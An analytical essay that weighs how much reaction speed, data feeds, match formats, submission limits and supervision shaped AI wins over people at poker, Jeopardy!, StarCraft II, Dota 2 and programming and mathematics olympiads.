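Extra time per decision doesn't explain the programs' wins. DeepStack took an average of 3 seconds per action and its opponents took 15, though some of them chose to play several games at once. Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when it played against copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals usually play.

Long matches favoured the machines. Each of Claudico's opponents played 20,000 hands in about two weeks, or more than 1,400 a day. Libratus's opponents averaged 1,500 a day for 20 days, playing from morning to evening according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck but makes the people more tired. AIVAT eases this trade-off by getting more information from each hand. DeepStack's opponents could also spread their hands over four weeks.

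### DeepStack's choice of opponents

DeepStack's margin was large partly because of the players it faced. Its developers accepted anyone who registered as a professional poker player, and Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialise in the two-player no-limit game, so the margin is weak evidence of how well DeepStack would have done against Libratus's opponents.

The prizes gave players who were far behind little reason to continue. The 11 who finished lost an average of 394 mbb per hand. The 22 who stopped early lost about 740, calculated from the individual results, which is almost what they would have lost by folding every hand. Some of them may have been careless or experimenting. The 394 figure is therefore a better guide to DeepStack's strength than the overall 486, though weaker players may also have been more likely to quit.

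### What the formats left untested

In the Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus matches, both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. Resetting the chips makes hands easier to compare, since an early loss doesn't affect later hands. It also favoured the programs, which could prepare for a single starting amount. The matches did not test how well players adjust as their chip totals change, which they have to do in a tournament.

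Two-player games also suited the programs' method. The developers aimed for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows such a strategy cannot lose on average, provided that the players take turns in each position. With three or more players, this guarantee no longer holds. The opponents of Claudico and Libratus specialized in the two-player game, so the format was hardly unfair to them, but the results could not show that a program would win against more opponents. Pluribus later won in six-player games.

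An equilibrium strategy isn't necessarily the best way to win money from weak players. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who spots an opponent's habits can win more than one who only avoids being exploited. Many mistakes still cost money against an equilibrium strategy, and DeepStack won more than 1,000 mbb per hand from some professionals. A skilled person might have won even more from them, but the matches did not measure that.

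A program that beats professionals can still have serious weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed in Go. To look for them in DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues used local best response, a technique that uses a program's own action probabilities to search for profitable replies. It won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of several earlier poker programs but lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. The researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might still find flaws. Because people play poker for money, Brown and Sandholm did not release the code of Libratus or Pluribus, which made independent tests of this kind harder.

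The results support the claim that Libratus was better than four leading specialists at two-player no-limit poker with 200 big blinds. They also make it likely that Pluribus could profit against strong professionals at a six-player table. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Noam Brown called Pluribus's results "a superhuman performance". His description is reasonable for the format he tested, but 20,000 hands against 15 people are limited evidence about poker in general.

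### Poker between language models

Researchers have since used poker to compare general-purpose language models. *Poker Arena* (2026) reports 50 tournaments among seven models. Claude finished first in 14 of them and gained 15,730 chips overall, with a 95% interval from 6,720 to 26,351. Grok came second with a gain of 3,705, but its interval included zero, so the gain may have been luck. Kimi lost 12,558 chips and was the only model whose whole interval was below zero.

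The other four models finished within 2,000 chips of one another, and *Poker Arena* describes them as statistically tied. That description fits these models better than it fit Claudico, because their totals were close as well as uncertain. No people took part, so the ranking does not show whether even Claude could beat a professional.

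## How much did reaction speed and direct data feeds decide on Jeopardy! and in video games?

On a quiz show with buzzers or in a real-time video game, a tenth of a second can settle who gets to act, whereas poker players take turns and gain little from deciding quickly. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II in 2018, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. All three programs received the game as data instead of reading it from a screen.

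Buzzer speed could account for most of Watson's lead in its better game, but Watson lost many practice games despite being faster. In the video games, the effect of the interface, meaning how a player receives information about the game and controls it, is harder to measure. DeepMind and OpenAI both changed some conditions after criticism, which gives partial evidence of its effect.

### How Watson received a clue and pressed the button

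A *Jeopardy!* board holds 30 clues in six categories. The first of three players to press a button after the host has read a clue may answer it. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. With Watson on stage, each clue went as follows:

1. The clue appeared on the screen, and Watson received it as a text file at the same moment.
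2. While the host read the clue aloud, Watson searched for an answer and estimated how likely it was to be right. It had about three seconds on average.
3. When the host finished, a person working for the show switched on a light and enabled the buttons, as Gondek (2010) explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* An electronic signal told Watson the same thing.
4. If Watson was confident enough, a solenoid, a magnetic plunger, pressed its button.

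The human players had no such signal. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, so anyone who waits for the light presses late. Skilled players therefore follow the host's voice and try to press just as the buttons start working. A well-timed press can beat a machine that waits for the signal, but a player who presses too early is locked out for half a second, a longer delay than waiting for the light would have caused. The lockout was an uneven rule because Watson never had to take that risk.

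A blog post at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, suggests that the text file also gave Watson a head start, because people find it hard to read a clue while someone else is reading it aloud. This probably mattered less than buzzer speed. Greg Lindsay, a former contestant who played against Watson in practice, writes in McKinsey's *Changing the game* that he normally read a clue in two seconds or less and pressed only if he knew the answer or had a strong guess. On most clues, a player like him has, like Watson, decided before the light comes on.

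### Stored text, excluded clues and practice

Watson could not use the internet during the match, as Lieberman (2011) notes in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, but it had 2,880 processor cores to search about 200 million pages of stored text, including Wikipedia and other encyclopedias. Its opponents, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, had only their memories. Morgan (2011), in *Humans Fight, But Watson’s Chips Beat Quiz Champs*, reports that IBM limited the collection to such summaries because raw material like novels would have confused the program.

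IBM and the show's producers also left out two kinds of clue that occur on the normal show. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes them as clues with pictures or sound and clues that need a spoken explanation from the host. Leaving them out helped Watson, which could not see or hear. Being unable to hear still hurt it at least once, when it repeated a wrong answer that a human player had just given.

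IBM prepared Watson for this match far more than its opponents could prepare themselves. In 2009 and 2010, Watson played 128 practice games against former contestants in a copy of the studio. IBM also used records of about 3,000 past episodes to model how people answer, bet and choose clues. Jennings and Rutter met Watson in a short practice round on January 13, 2011, which Watson won with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400 and Rutter's $1,200. An IBM representative told Berwald that nobody changed the system after that round.

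Most people start with the lowest-value clue in a category and work down, but Watson looked in the lower rows for Daily Doubles, which are usually there. Each game has three, and only the player who selects one may answer it, after placing a bet. The rules did not favour Watson in this. Lindsay copied the approach in his three practice games and won them all.

### What the buzzer was worth

The match consisted of two games, and the higher total won.

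| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Second game | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
| Total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

A simple example shows how a faster press can produce a large lead without better knowledge. Suppose that two players each know the answers to 80% of the clues, independently of each other. Both know the answer to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the clues, and each is the only one to know it on another 16%. If one player wins 80% of the contested buzzes, the two players answer

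0.16 + 0.80 × 0.64 ≈ 67% and 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.64 ≈ 29%

of the clues. With equal chances on the buzzer, each would answer 48%.

IBM's own figures make a more realistic version possible. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) estimated how often people try to answer, how often they are right when they do, and how often Watson would win the buzzer against two such people.

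| Human players | Clues attempted | Correct when answering | Contested buzzes won by Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 80% |
| The 100 best | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| The 10 best | 85.5% | 91.5% | 70% |

If all three players were equally quick, Watson would win only a third of the buzzes that all three wanted. Suppose that Watson knew exactly as much as two of the ten best human players, so that each of the three attempted 85.5% of the clues independently. Both opponents would stay silent on 0.145², or about 2%, of the clues. If Watson won 70% of the buzzes it had to contest, it would get the first chance to answer on

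0.855 × (0.02 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 60%

of the clues, and each opponent would get it on about 20%.

Morgan's clue-by-clue record of the scores implies that in the first televised game, Watson correctly answered 35 of the 57 clues open to all three players, Rutter 10 and Jennings 9. A buzzer advantage alone could have produced most of that lead, so the score doesn't establish whether Watson knew more than its opponents. In the second game, Watson correctly answered fewer than half of the clues on the board.

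Watson's practice games show that buzzer speed alone was not enough to win consistently. Watson probably had its largest buzzer advantage against average contestants, yet it won only 47 of 73 games against them. An improved version won 39 of 55 against former champions. Betting and the choice of clues also mattered a lot. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, Watson won 70% of games with its full set of strategies but only 50% with simple rules of thumb. Running the same simulator with equal chances on the buzzer would be a good way to estimate how much Watson's success depended on speed.

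The last clue of each game, Final Jeopardy, does not use the buzzer. All three players have 30 seconds to write an answer. Jennings and Rutter got both of these clues right, while Watson missed one by answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Two clues are too few to compare the players' knowledge, but the format suggests a better test, in which every player would answer every clue separately.

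### How IBM and the players saw it

IBM considered the arrangement fair for a contest with people, according to IEEE Spectrum. Watson received each clue no earlier than its opponents and had to press a physical button. Lindsay writes that IBM and Sony, which owned the show, had argued for months over whether Watson would need a mechanical hand. The hand meant that Watson couldn't buzz in electronically, but it still received an exact signal.

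Lindsay expected Watson to be extremely fast on the buzzer and unbeatable with 30 seconds to answer in Final Jeopardy. His strategy was to steer it into categories full of wordplay, where it might take longer to find an answer, and to bet heavily on Daily Doubles. He did not call the contest unfair, and said that playing Watson had made him a better player. The UMBC post leaves open whether Watson's head start was unfair, since people and computers each have natural advantages.

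IBM's view is reasonable if the claim is that Watson could win at *Jeopardy!*, because timing the buzzer is part of the game. Morgan gives Jennings's skill with the buzzer as one reason for his 74 straight wins on the show. IBM's view is much less convincing if the claim is, as Watson's project leader Ferrucci (2013) later put it, that Watson was better at answering questions. Before the match, he and his colleagues had warned that a few games would not give statistically meaningful results about that ability.

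### AlphaStar with and without a camera

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. The screen shows only part of the map in detail, so a person has to keep moving the view, called the camera, and can miss an attack elsewhere.

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the StarCraft II professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. It could see the details of every visible unit on the whole map at once, though it could not see areas hidden from its own units. All ten games used one map and only one of the game's three factions, which TLO did not normally play.

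Average actions per minute seemed to favour the human players. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives 277 for the program, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had raised TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both players. A few seconds of very precise control can decide a battle without raising the average much. Canaan and colleagues report that AlphaStar was criticised mainly for how efficiently it controlled many units at once.

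DeepMind then trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera. It was almost as strong as the whole-map version on the company's internal rating scale. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game, but that prototype had trained for only seven days. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicks, quicker reactions or the whole-map view.

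The internal ratings support part of that conclusion, since they suggest that the camera weakened AlphaStar only slightly, at least against other programs. But they compare two ways of seeing the map, so they don't measure the effect of clicks. MaNa's single win is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because he was playing a less trained program and had already played five games against AlphaStar.

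A later version played under stricter limits, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues set out in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, with each camera movement counting as one. The limit was looser than it sounds. One action could combine choosing a unit, giving an order and picking a target, which the game's own counter may record as three. The ceiling was therefore up to

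22 × 3 × 12 = 792

actions per minute on that counter. In practice, AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259, depending on its race, compared with 234 to 317 for people. Oriol Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that further limits over longer periods kept the average reasonable. AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. It could therefore react late to a surprise.

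Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of these limits in simplified tests between programs. The camera limit and a much lower limit on actions both made AlphaStar weaker. Training and playing under a higher action limit also made it weaker, which surprised them. They suggest that a program allowed to act faster may spend its training refining its control of individual units and learn fewer strategies.

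The new version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, while TLO's was about 6,336. Under the server's rating model, AlphaStar would be expected to win about 46% of games against TLO with its best race, whereas the earlier version had beaten him 5–0.

The stricter limits may explain some of that difference, but other conditions had changed too. The new version played all three races on four maps. TLO's rating reflects his ordinary games, while in December he had played a race he did not usually play. Each of AlphaStar's ratings is based on only 30 games, so the standard error is at least 130 points. To isolate the effect of the limits, the same program would have to play the same people with and without them.

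AlphaStar kept some advantages. It could select units anywhere on the map and aim more accurately than a person at places outside the camera's view. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper, said playing against it felt "very fair". In the October announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said the limits made the games compelling, though he could still spot weaknesses.

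### OpenAI Five's view of the game

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each copy received about 16,000 values describing the game every time it chose an action, which was 7.5 times a second.

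OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, reacted to new events in 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. The typical human reaction time is slightly slower, at 250 milliseconds, but that figure comes from controlled experiments in which people know what to watch for. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that people probably react more slowly during a game. A player also has to be looking at the right part of the map to notice an event. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noted moments when the program interrupted a spell or combined several heroes' abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

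OpenAI used the data feed instead of screen images because its researchers wanted to study strategy and because producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. They did not believe that the feed significantly biased comparisons with people, but their reasons for using it do not show how much it helped.

There is better evidence about the other conditions, because OpenAI removed several restrictions while the program was still losing some of its matches.

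| Date | Human side | Main restrictions besides the small hero pool | OpenAI Five's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | Same heroes for both teams, extra couriers, no invisibility | 4–0 |
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Extra couriers | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | Extra couriers | 1–2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Two professional teams | Heroes chosen in advance | 0–2 |
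| October 2018 to February 2019 | Three professional teams | Varied | 10–0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Teams chose from 17 heroes | 2–0 |

Couriers carry items to the heroes, and giving each player one made the game simpler. OpenAI Five lost both matches soon after OpenAI removed this simplification, but it also faced strong professionals, so the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the losses.

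The August losses show that a direct data feed was not enough to beat professionals. OpenAI (2019) attributes the later wins to eight times as much training. The final version won 99.9% of games against the version that lost in August, but those games used newer rules that only the final version had trained on.

### Seventeen heroes and a public test

The restriction on heroes remained to the end. Dota 2 had 117 heroes at the time, but OG and OpenAI Five could choose from only 17. Two teams can pick about 4.9 million pairs of line-ups from 17 heroes and about 22 quadrillion from 117. OG had the same choices as the program, but its players could not use much of what they knew about the other 100 heroes.

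The choice of heroes mattered even within the small pool. OpenAI reports that the human team's only win on August 5, 2018, came after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program. Before the match with OG, OpenAI also tried training with up to 25 heroes. With this larger pool, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. It probably would have lost to OG in the full game with any interface, so the hero restriction may have mattered more to the result than the data feed did.

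Five days after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, which is still 99.0%.

It lost its 42 games to only 29 of the 3,193 teams. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games, though selecting teams by their wins inflates that figure. Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten games in a row. If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, nobody would do that by luck. The team had either found a weakness or was much stronger than most of the others. The average of 99.4% doesn't show this, much as KataGo's strength against professionals didn't show its weakness to the cyclic attack. OG had played only two games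 against this version and had no comparable chance to experiment.

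## What does a first place or gold-medal score mean when a program enters a programming contest?

In a programming contest, people write programs that solve set problems, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden test data. An AI system usually makes far more attempts than the human contestants do. It can write thousands of candidate programs, submit the most promising ones and keep the best score. By contrast, when OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 program, human teams had thousands of chances to find a way to beat it.

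A gold-medal score shows that a system, together with its method of choosing among candidate programs, produced enough correct ones in the time allowed. The number of attempts and weak supervision make several of the medal claims hard to interpret beyond that. OpenAI's win at the AtCoder finals in 2026 is stronger evidence because its system solved two problems that none of the twelve human finalists solved.

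### The rules for human contestants

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a leading contest for secondary-school students. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. Under the IOI (2025) contest rules, contestants see their score on every subtask after each answer they submit, and their best score on each subtask counts. They may submit once per minute until the last 15 minutes, when they may submit more often.

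The ICPC World Finals is a championship for university teams. A submitted solution earns credit only if it passes every test. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and total time breaks ties (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

The contest website AtCoder invites 12 people to each of its two finals in Tokyo. The Algorithm final has problems with exact solutions. The Heuristic final has one open-ended problem, such as planning deliveries, and contestants keep improving their score.

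| Contest | Contestant | Time | Problems | Cost of a wrong or weak submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | One person | Two days of 5 hours | 6 | None, but at most 50 submissions per problem |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Three people sharing one computer | 5 hours | 12 | 20 minutes, if the team later solves the problem |
| AtCoder Heuristic final 2025 | One person | 10 hours | 1 | None, but a five-minute wait before the next |
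| AtCoder Algorithm final 2026 | One person | 7 hours | 5 | 5 minutes |

IOI contestants may not bring notes, books, calculators or watches, and running a "ping" command to another machine can lead to disqualification. These rules leave no way to consult an AI model. The ICPC rules for regional rounds also forbid internet access and contact with coaches. AtCoder has been less strict outside its finals. In announcing the 2025 Algorithm final, maroonrk also offered an unrated online version with no restrictions on AI use.

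A medal depends on how a contestant ranks against the others. About one IOI contestant in twelve wins gold. *From code to reasoning* (Raxmatullayeva, 2026) counts 386 contestants at the 2026 IOI, which would mean about 32 gold medals. The score needed for gold was about 360 out of 600 in 2024, 438 in 2025 and 361 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. At the ICPC World Finals, only the top four teams win gold.

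### How OpenAI chose its submissions in 2024

AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, generated up to a million candidate programs for a problem and submitted ten of them. OpenAI used a similar approach at the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 that had extra training in programming. The company's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system worked:

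1. The researchers gave the model one subtask at a time, and it generated 10,000 candidate programs for each. (The paper's account of the contest itself gives the figure as 10,000 per problem.)
2. The model wrote further programs to produce random test inputs and to check that they were valid. The system kept 256 inputs per subtask.
3. The system ran the candidates on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster. Correct programs usually agree with one another, so they tend to end up together.
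4. It gave each cluster a score based on a learned estimate of quality and on errors in the tests. A cluster's score fell each time the system submitted a program from it. The researchers had tuned this scoring on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submitted the top candidate from the top cluster, starting with the hardest subtasks and moving from one to the next. Once it had solved a subtask, it stopped working on it.

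The system had ten hours and 50 submissions per problem, like the human contestants. It scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 candidate programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added 57 points.

OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection method. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The candidates therefore included programs worth about 149 more points than the system scored in the contest, but the selection method had not picked them. Programmers also need to be able to tell which programs are correct, since outside a contest there is usually no judge with a complete set of hidden tests.

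The limit of 50 was the same for everyone, but its effect was uneven. To use all 150 submissions in a five-hour session, a person would have to send one every two minutes, which leaves hardly any time to think. The program could easily use them all. But the limit also took away a much larger advantage the program would otherwise have had, as the 362 points show.

OpenAI later had its newer model, o3, generate 1,024 programs for each of the same problems and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This simpler method scored 395.64, enough for gold under the normal submission limit. Because the olympiad was already over, its problems could in principle have leaked into the model's training data, which would make the score much weaker evidence of ability. OpenAI reports that the training data ended before the contest and that a search found no trace of the problems.

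The paper doesn't report how much computation it took to generate the candidates. A large amount would weaken a claim that the program is efficient, but it would not affect the comparison between 213 and 362 points.

### What repeated attempts are worth

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

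1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model solves a much harder problem once in 5,000 attempts, it has a 1% chance of success with 50 submissions and an 86% chance with 10,000, which shows why OpenAI's score rose so far with 10,000 submissions.

The 64% applies only if a judge identifies the correct attempt. The IOI's judge does this by testing every submission and counting the best score. If a model wrote fifty programs but could submit only one, and had no way to tell good candidates from bad ones, its chance of solving the problem would still be 2%.

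Attempts by the same model are also rarely independent, because it may repeat the same mistake every time. A model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others would have an average success rate of 2% whether it made one attempt per problem or 50. Real systems fall somewhere between that 2% and the 64% expected from 50 independent attempts.

NVIDIA's tests on the 2025 IOI problems show how much the number of submissions can matter. Ficek and colleagues trained two models for programming contests, Nano-CC and the larger Ultra-CC. In each of the five rounds of their method, GenCorrect, the model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that behave differently from one another. The model then uses the subtask scores to write better candidates in the next round.

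| Submissions per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, with no selection | 291 | 304 |
| 10 | 361 | 344 |
| 50 | 468 | 502 |

Ficek and colleagues report that Ultra-CC needed three rounds, or 30 submissions per problem, to pass the gold threshold of 438.3, while Nano-CC needed four rounds, or 40 submissions per problem. Ultra-CC scored 134 points below the threshold with one attempt per problem and 64 points above it with fifty.

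Some of this gain reflects skill at correcting mistakes. Human contestants also see their subtask scores and revise their programs, so a system that uses this feedback well is showing a skill the contest rewards. The gain would be less impressive if it came only from generating more candidate programs.

### Supervision at the 2025 olympiad

The IOI invited AI companies to take part in 2025, with different terms for onsite and online entrants, according to the committee's minutes from IOI (2025). Staff watched the onsite entrant and checked that it had no internet access and no meaningful human help. Online entrants competed under an "honour system" and had to state that nobody had verified or supervised their run for human involvement. Both could say that they had followed the same time and submission limits as the students. The organisers asked every company to wait a week before publishing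 its result, so that the students would get attention first.

IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) record one company taking part on site and four elsewhere. OpenAI entered online. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), its system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models, none of them trained specifically for the olympiad.

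The lack of supervision is the detail most likely to change what this result means. A single hint from a good programmer could add many points on a hard problem. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI gave one, but the only support for the claim that the system worked alone is the company's word.

Other evidence makes the score itself believable. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that also reached gold on the 2025 problems, using models that anyone can download. It grouped candidate solutions into clusters and, within each cluster, submitted those with the longest reasoning first. The researchers ran it with the official graders and the limit of 50 submissions. A system could therefore reach a gold-level score without secret human help, although this one did so in a test outside the contest.

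The starting time matters much less. The committee expected remote entrants to start an hour after the students. If each system had five hours, starting later gave it no extra time, though a person who wanted to help it could have studied the problems during that hour.

OpenAI was also a new sponsor of the olympiad. Delegates from Mexico and Canada asked how much the AI companies were paying, but the organisers would not give a figure. Many delegates were angry that the committee had told them so little. Sponsorship could influence the terms of entry, such as whether a company may compete without supervision. It is unlikely to have changed the scores, because an automatic judge awards the points.

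### Twelve problems out of twelve at the ICPC

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the best human team solved 11 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the teams, had five hours and submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge.

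Google's model competed remotely and started ten minutes after the human teams, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025). Like the teams, it had five hours, so the late start hardly matters.

OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (2025) describes its solutions as correct on the first try. An experimental model solved the remaining problem after nine submissions. If the first eight were wrong, they would have added

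8 × 20 = 160 minutes

of penalty time. That could not have cost OpenAI first place, because penalties only separate teams that have solved equally many problems.

Developers who test a model after a contest can use many more submissions and still claim a medal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA model later solved 10 of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. In the five-hour contest, a team that solved a problem on its hundredth submission would receive 33 hours of penalty time for the failed attempts. Ten solved problems would still rank above the fourth-placed team, which won gold with nine. The claim of gold is therefore correct under the scoring rules, although no human team would attempt to work this way.

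OpenAI's first-try solutions are better evidence than that, because repeated help from the judge can't explain them. GPT-5 may still have written many candidates for each problem before the system submitted one. If so, the result would be weaker evidence of how reliable a single attempt is.

The working conditions also differed. On jonathanirvings's blog at Codeforces, another contest website, a commenter quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and found the wording suspicious. An OpenAI researcher later confirmed that the system could run its code but had no internet access. The human teams could run code too, so the bigger difference was probably that each team shared one computer. Only one team member can type at a time, while several models can work at once.

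More computers might have helped the best team finish its programs sooner, but not necessarily solve Problem C, which both AI systems solved and no human team did. The computing power behind the two systems matters for claims about cost or efficiency, but OpenAI's system still solved every problem in five hours.

### NVIDIA's score at the 2026 olympiad

In February 2026, the IOI's president wanted to hold another AI contest that summer "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025", according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). The committee had not yet agreed, but it formed a working group, and one member said it would need a clear plan by June.

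NVIDIA ran its own system during the olympiad in August, before the problems became public. The system used a version of Ultra-CC that Ficek and colleagues had adapted using the 2025 problems, and it scored 535.4 points. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system outscored the top contestant on a set of IOI problems.

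The researchers write that they kept to the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access. They acknowledge that the run was unofficial and that nobody from the IOI supervised it.

Even with this gap in supervision, the gold-level score seems well supported. The system passed the gold threshold of 361.12 by 174 points, and a little help or luck would hardly account for that much. Its win over Xu, the top student, seems probable but less certain, because the lead was 37 points, less than half the value of a single problem. One hint could have made that difference, and so could chance, since the system took part only once.

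The amount of searching also affects the comparison. GenCorrect can generate up to 200 candidate programs per problem in each of five rounds, or as many as 6,000 for the six problems. Xu wrote his programs in two five-hour sessions and said he was very nervous before the second. NVIDIA plans to release the model and the code to run it, which would let others measure how much its score varies. But future versions could have been trained on the 2026 problems, so only the original could be tested fairly on them.

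### A human win and two defeats at AtCoder

OpenAI both sponsored and competed in AtCoder's Heuristic final in July 2025, according to *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025). The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points. OpenAI's model came second with 1.65 trillion, ahead of the 11 other people. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin at about 9.5% and reports that Dębiak was "completely exhausted" afterwards.

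The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for ten hours without help and that OpenAI did not reveal which model it was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much computing power or special training it had. Psyho's win was more impressive if the model had a great deal, but if it had little, OpenAI might have won with more. OpenAI's sponsorship of the contest is not much of a concern, since its model lost.

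Psyho did better on the final's only problem in ten hours, but one problem is too small a sample to show that he was the better programmer on problems of this kind. The model had also led for most of the day.

Sakana AI's agent has since won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, one of AtCoder's regular online contests. The company reports that the agent finished ahead of 804 people and that the computing cost about $1,300. Readers can at least use that figure to judge whether the win would be worth paying for, which they can't do for OpenAI's results.

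OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in 2026 and won both. The Heuristic final lasted two days, and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem intended to favour people. Psyho nevertheless said that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors" and guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

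The overnight pause in submissions may have favoured the program. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) states that nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00, but the listed rules don't require anyone to stop working. The finalists had to sleep, while OpenAI's agent may have worked through the night. If Psyho's estimate is roughly right, ten extra hours would not explain the whole lead.

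The scoring rules also make luck an unlikely explanation. Contestants saw provisional scores during the contest, but the final ranking used new test inputs and counted only each contestant's last valid submission. A program that sent many versions could not win just because one of them happened to suit the provisional tests. The IOI, in contrast, keeps the best score from any submission.

The Algorithm final gives the clearest result. It had five problems worth 8,300 points in total (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, 2026) and lasted seven hours (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system solved all five problems, while the best human finalist solved three and scored 4,300. Nobody else solved problems C or E.

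The number of wrong submissions could not have changed who won, because each one added five minutes to a contestant's time, and time only broke ties on points. Finalists could also keep trying with the same penalty, so the rules did not give the program extra attempts.

OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing power during the contest. It had no internet access. He did not expect it to struggle, because it had usually solved earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. This time it needed about three hours for problem D and longer for E.

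Those hours of failure on D and E also count against the possible suspicion that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, had advance access to the problems. Such access would have made the result worthless, but a system that had seen the solutions would presumably not have spent hours on wrong attempts while people watched.

The computing budget matters for some claims. If OpenAI ran hundreds of copies of the model in parallel, each finalist competed against something more like a large team, so the result would be poor evidence that one copy could beat a finalist. It would still show that the whole system could solve, in seven hours, problems that some of the best competitive programmers in the world could not.

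### Who graded the mathematics?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs, which people must read and mark. *International Mathematical Olympiad*, an encyclopedia article, describes two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems and no calculators allowed. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Each team's leaders agree on its marks with coordinators from the host country, and a jury settles disputes.

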